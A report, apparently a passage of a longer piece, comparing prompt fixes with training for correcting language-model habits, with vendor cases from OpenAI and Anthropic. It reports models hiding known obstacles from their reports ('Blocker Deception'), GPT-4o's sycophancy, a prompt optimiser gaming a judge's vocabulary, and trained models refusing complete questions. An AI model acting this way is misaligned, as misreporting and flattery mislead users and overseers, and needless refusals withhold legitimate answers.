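The prompt did as well as plain reinforcement learning on one model and slightly better on the other. Only the more elaborate training, Judge-Then-Solve, beat the prompt, by 36 points for DeepSeek but by less than 7 for Qwen3. DeepSeek gained more because it noticed more of the missing premises after this training, 88.7% compared with 56.5% with the prompt. Qwen3 noticed about 73% either way, so training could only help it act on the gaps it already noticed.

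Judge-Then-Solve also declined to answer complete questions most often, 7.6% of the time with the DeepSeek model and 5.3% with Qwen3. A hospital may accept that, but the operator of a shopping assistant might prefer the prompt. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, and each question came in a single message.

### Learning to check an answer

Self-checks on finished answers fail when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training improves that judgment. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same maths problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were correct.

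The models then judged another model's solutions. For the smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, training to solve problems left judging accuracy at about 46%, while training to judge raised it to 62.3%. Training the 3-billion-parameter model to solve problems lowered its judging accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%. At 7 billion parameters, both kinds of training raised judging accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

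The versions that had only practised judging also solved about as many new problems as the others. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model got 38.4% right after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve. The version trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Every problem included the facts needed to solve it, so the results don't show whether such training helps a model notice a missing fact. They do suggest that a developer who wants reliable self-checks should reward them directly, at least in small models.

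### Was the comparison with prompts fair?

Training beat all four runtime fixes on all five Stanford models, but the comparison favoured training. The training problems came from the same collection as the test problems and were split by the same recipe, with the question always first. The models could have learned patterns in this format that no prompt described, such as how many facts usually follow the question. The transfer to databases and API calls partly answers this objection, though those conversations used the same recipe too.

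Chen and colleagues did not refine the prompts as they did the fine-tuned model. They didn't try paraphrases, include an example conversation or adapt the wording to each model. For the fine-tuned model, they used a separate set of problems to choose among versions, though this choice mattered little, since always taking the last version changed scores by at most 2.6 points.

Training added 22.4 points on average, while neither prompt added more than 7.0 on any model. Judging by the experiments of Sclar and colleagues, a change of format alone would usually not close that gap. But a single sentence made Llama-3.3-70B refuse most disguised requests, so a better-worded deferral rule could conceivably do much better. The experiment shows that training works on five small models from 2024 and that these particular prompts don't, but it didn't test a carefully optimised prompt.

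### Optimised prompts that beat reinforcement learning

Programs can now do that optimising. The best-known is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared directly with reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a few practice tasks, and collect the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
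2. Show all of this to a language model and ask it to diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt.
3. Try the new prompt on the same tasks. If it does better, add it to a pool and score it on a larger set.
4. Pick the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one task. This keeps an unusual prompt alive even if its average is low.

The researchers gave reinforcement learning 24,000 practice runs per benchmark and GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051. The table shows test scores for Qwen3-8B.

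| | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several searches | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025, competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

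GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, which is the strongest evidence against a general preference for training. Most of its lead comes from the two search tasks. There, the starting prompt for the second search listed little more than the fields to read and produce. GEPA's version added that the first search had usually covered one part of the question and that the second should look for whatever was missing. The model could follow this advice, but the starting prompt gave no indication that it was needed. Reinforcement learning raised the HotpotQA score by only one point, so it may also have been a weak baseline there.

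A better description of the job adds less on the two maths benchmarks, where the results were a near tie and a six-point loss. The loss was on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to about two problems.

An optimised prompt can also be moved between models, whereas an adapter works only on the model it was trained for. Prompts that GEPA produced for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points when reused unchanged, compared with 12.2 points for prompts produced for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

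In a later paper, *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include some of GEPA's creators, write that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match the gains from training. They alternated the two methods on predicting the output of code, on maths and on a hard version of HoVer, and the combination beat either method alone. From the learning curves, they estimated that it would level off at 47.4%, 49.2% and 25.0% on the three tasks respectively, compared with 43.0%, 46.4% and 17.3% for reinforcement learning. The combination also changed the model less, which matters if an operator expects to retrain it. When models trained on maths were then trained on HoVer, the one trained with reinforcement learning stayed near 0%, whereas the one trained with the combined method learned the new task almost as well as a fresh model.

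Some of the gains from prompt optimisation come from simple formatting instructions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on a standard maths test, mainly with a prompt that told it to output only the final answer in a box. Hand-written prompts made no significant difference. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that when the first prompt for GSM8K was defective, GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%, while a method that tests explicit hypotheses about what is wrong reached 87.6%.

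Other researchers have improved on GEPA or simplified it. *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) found that repeatedly revising a single prompt matches or beats GEPA with fewer runs. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changes how GEPA allocates feedback. On a task that involves tracking what a user has asked for in a dialogue, it found better prompts than GEPA with half the budget. That task is closer to a sharded conversation than any of GEPA's six original benchmarks. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to rewrite the prompt of a model that reviews another model's tool calls, with gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points over a hand-written prompt. A judge gate's prompt would be a natural candidate for the same kind of optimization.

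None of these experiments optimised a rule about waiting. An operator could do so by starting from the Stanford rule and optimising it on sharded conversations. The score would need to be chosen carefully, because if it counted only premature answers, a prompt that never let the model answer would score best. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, and the system was no better at identifying defects.

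### Training a prompt into the weights

In prompt distillation, also called context distillation, a developer writes an instruction that works and then trains the model to behave as if the instruction were always there. Snell, Klein and Zhong described an early version in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student model writes a reply without seeing the instruction, and a teacher model that does see it assigns a probability to each token in the reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

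The procedure resembles the second Stanford stage, except that here the teacher has text the student lacks, whereas in the Stanford method both have the same facts in a different arrangement. The student therefore learns the instruction's effects, good or bad. Distilling the Stanford deferral rule into Llama-3.1-8B would probably make its 13-point loss permanent. If a rule works, distilling it would save the operator the cost of sending it with every request, and the rule would no longer compete with 30 other lines in the prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest a related use as future work, in which a copy of the model explicitly instructed to defer would teach the turns before the last.

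Simple fine-tuning may be enough to change a model's style. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025), who work for Restack, a company in this business, wanted replies that sound natural when spoken aloud. Fine-tuning on only 100 simulated examples beat a system prompt, without making the content worse. Two of the models they trained, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are closed, but the vendor fine-tunes them on a customer's data, so an operator does not always need the weights.

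### Training models to follow system prompts

A developer can also train the model to follow system prompts more closely in general, so that the rules operators write work. For *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat and used them to build training examples and tests. Training on realistic examples helped considerably. So did classifier-free guidance, a runtime method that compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. The researchers still concluded that current techniques do not make models follow system prompts reliably.

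*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on to estimate how well each candidate token fits the system prompt. As the model writes, the software uses these estimates to rerank the most likely tokens. The method beat prompting alone and other methods of the same kind, with a moderate amount of extra computation. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many closed products don't provide.

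Developers can also train a model to follow a particular setting, as with the reasoning-effort controls on many current models. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) studied such a control in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and, separately, a prompt that gave Qwen3-14B a token limit. The prompt shortened the reasoning by 12 to 17%, but the number in it hardly mattered. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on hard science questions rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. An instruction can therefore shift a model's behaviour in the intended direction even when the number in it has little effect, which matters for any rule that tells a model to ask at most three questions. The two experiments used different models, so they don't show that a trained setting works better than a prompt.

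## Prompt fixes in released products

OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain their own models, but both have also used system prompts to correct habits in released products. The cases below, from 2025 and 2026, are harder to interpret than the experiments because the companies often changed several things at once and published few numbers.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

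The two prompts became public because someone extracted them from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one dropped that line and told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the old prompt. He wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. OpenAI's official post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), instead attributes the behaviour to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful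 alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the line about matching the user's vibe as the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the problem began. If so, the line cannot be the whole explanation, but it could have made the flattery worse with the new weights even if it did no harm with the old ones. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure flattery in the old and new weights with each of the two prompts, and its account includes no such comparison.

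OpenAI also gives no figure for how much the new prompt helped, describing it only as a way to mitigate much of the harm quickly. The rollback to the older model started the next day, so any improvement users noticed on Tuesday probably came from the rollback.

OpenAI had missed the problem because none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The tests it did run had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

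### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one. OpenAI then found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered.

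Choosing Nerdy gave the model a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. The excerpt that OpenAI published does not mention creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with it as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to be higher for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem that didn't.

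OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The absolute numbers could still be very different. In a hypothetical example, mentions would triple in both cases if they rose from 2 to 6 per hundred replies with the prompt and from 2 to 6 per ten thousand without it.

OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through the model's training data. The reward made creature metaphors more common in the replies the model wrote during training, and developers then reused some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

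As its first remedy, the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, the shares above imply that total mentions fell by about two thirds. This worked without retraining, by removing a prompt that brought the habit out.

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning creatures to the developer prompt in Codex, its coding agent.

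OpenAI gives no figure for how well that instruction worked. This habit should be among the easiest to measure, since a word search finds most instances. The company published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so a user could run the same tasks with and without it and count the mentions of creatures. Users who like the goblins can also use the command to bring them back, which would be much harder if OpenAI had trained the habit out of the weights.

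### A word limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, a prompt fix in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a side effect that the company measured. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor, and Anthropic wanted to shorten its output before release. The company used training, product changes and new prompt instructions. One instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps where it runs a command or opens a file) and 100 words in its final reply. The final reply could be longer if the task required it, but the 25-word limit had no such exception.

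According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the instruction went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. As part of an existing investigation into complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

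The instruction may have lowered quality because the model's later steps build on the text it writes between tool calls. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. The company does not say which of the two limits lowered quality, or how much text they cut.

A drop on one evaluation out of many can also be due to chance. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it will see at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Finding the drop in two models makes chance less likely, although both may have been tested on the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations or tasks it used. But removing a sentence from a prompt is easy, so it made sense to do so without waiting for stronger evidence.

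Most of the complaints had other causes, since they began in early March. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a feature that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session was idle for an hour. A bug made the feature delete old reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

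That bug shows a risk of clearing premature answers out of a conversation. Deleting "3 hours" from the snowball conversation would probably help the model, but deleting its reasons for earlier decisions can leave it unable to continue sensibly.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

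### Shorter prompts and fewer prohibitions

Three months later, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models, such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, according to Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Older models still get the full version.

The team removed many of the examples because the newest models did better without them. Shihipar said the examples were less creative than what the models came up with on their own. The team also replaced some prohibitions with background information. He said Claude strongly tends to obey a "do not" and gets confused when a user later asks for the forbidden thing.

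Wu advises looking for cases in which an instruction would be wrong. The old prompt told Claude to always verify changes to a program's user interface. That is good advice perhaps nine times out of ten, but it wastes time when someone only wants a word changed on a button. The new version says that sending requests to the server usually doesn't fully show what users will experience, and that Claude should run the program after larger changes. Wu wasn't satisfied with that wording either, because "larger" is vague.

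Willison quotes similar advice from OpenAI, which recommends that developers using GPT-5.6 remove repeated instructions and examples and simplify tool descriptions. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut costs by 33 to 67%.

These are the vendors' findings on their own products, and neither company isolated the effect of prohibitions. OpenAI's figures combine several kinds of cuts. Wu and Shihipar gave no figures for quality, although Shihipar said that the rewrite took a lot of testing. The advice to remove repetition seems to conflict with the experiment in which repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. Both results may be right, since the experiment measured compliance and the advice concerns how well the model does the job, and a coding agent that follows every line of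 a long prompt can still write worse code.

Two of the four clauses in the Stanford deferral rule are prohibitions. With a recent model, an operator could try replacing these with the reason for them, for example that customers often leave the detail that changes the answer until last. Nobody has compared the two versions. The interview is no reason to shorten prompts for small models like those in the Stanford experiment, because Anthropic kept the long prompt for its older models.

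Claude Code users also dislike the opposite of a premature answer, as when Claude finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue, so the Claude Code team is building tests for habits of this kind. Shihipar added that the tool Claude uses to ask the user a question is hard to evaluate, partly because people differ in how often they want it to ask. An operator tuning a deferral rule will have the same difficulty.

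### Unreported obstacles in Codex

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex and says that they substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

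It is hard to tell from "substantially" how much of the problem is left. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but doesn't say what Astra was compared with. A doubled rate could mean 2% of tasks or 60%. If the rate had doubled, an instruction that halved it would only return it to its earlier level.

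There is some reason to expect a prompt to work well here. The system card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the model has apparently detected the problem and left it out of its report. Gu and colleagues found that prompts helped most in a similar situation, when a model had already detected a missing premise but answered anyway. Mentioning a missing file also takes only one sentence and doesn't require the model to do the task differently.

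This habit is much harder for users to spot than flattery or goblins, because a report that leaves out an obstacle looks like a report of a job that went well. An operator could test for it by removing a file the task needs and checking whether the final report mentions the missing file. The test should also include tasks with nothing missing, in case the instruction makes the model report problems that don't exist.

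The added instructions are part of Codex, but OpenAI also sells both models to developers who build their own products. Those developers would need to write and test an instruction themselves. The creature instruction had the same limit because it was also part of the Codex prompt.

The launch also drew complaints that this instruction was not meant to address. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw the models go round in unproductive loops, give confusing replies and stop before finishing a task. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. In a post quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the models needed to become nicer to work with and called this a priority for upcoming releases.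 He didn't say how OpenAI would do it, but the mention of future releases suggests that the company doesn't expect to fix everything with prompts.

### Undoing a prompt and undoing training

OpenAI used prompts as stopgaps for GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. GPT-4o needed the stopgap for only about a day because OpenAI could restore the previous version. Restoring old weights can therefore be nearly as quick as changing a prompt. GPT-5.5 was harder to fix because the habit had entered its training, and going back to GPT-5.4 would have meant losing any other improvements in the new model. Most operators who rent a model are in a similar position, since they can switch to an older version only while the vendor offers it.

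Prompt changes and training changes both caused damage that pre-release tests did not detect. GPT-4o's new reward passed because no test measured sycophancy, and Claude Code's word limit passed because the first set of evaluations was too narrow. Mentions of goblins spread through several models before anyone traced them to a reward for a personality that few people used.

Damage from a prompt is usually easier to contain than damage from training. Once Anthropic deleted the word limit, new sessions no longer included it. The Nerdy reward, by contrast, affected conversations without the Nerdy prompt, and the replies it encouraged went into the training data for a later model. A prompt can also have a lasting effect if a developer trains on replies written under it. An operator who saves conversations for later fine-tuning should therefore record which prompt each one used, to avoid training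 a model on the effects of an instruction that has been withdrawn.
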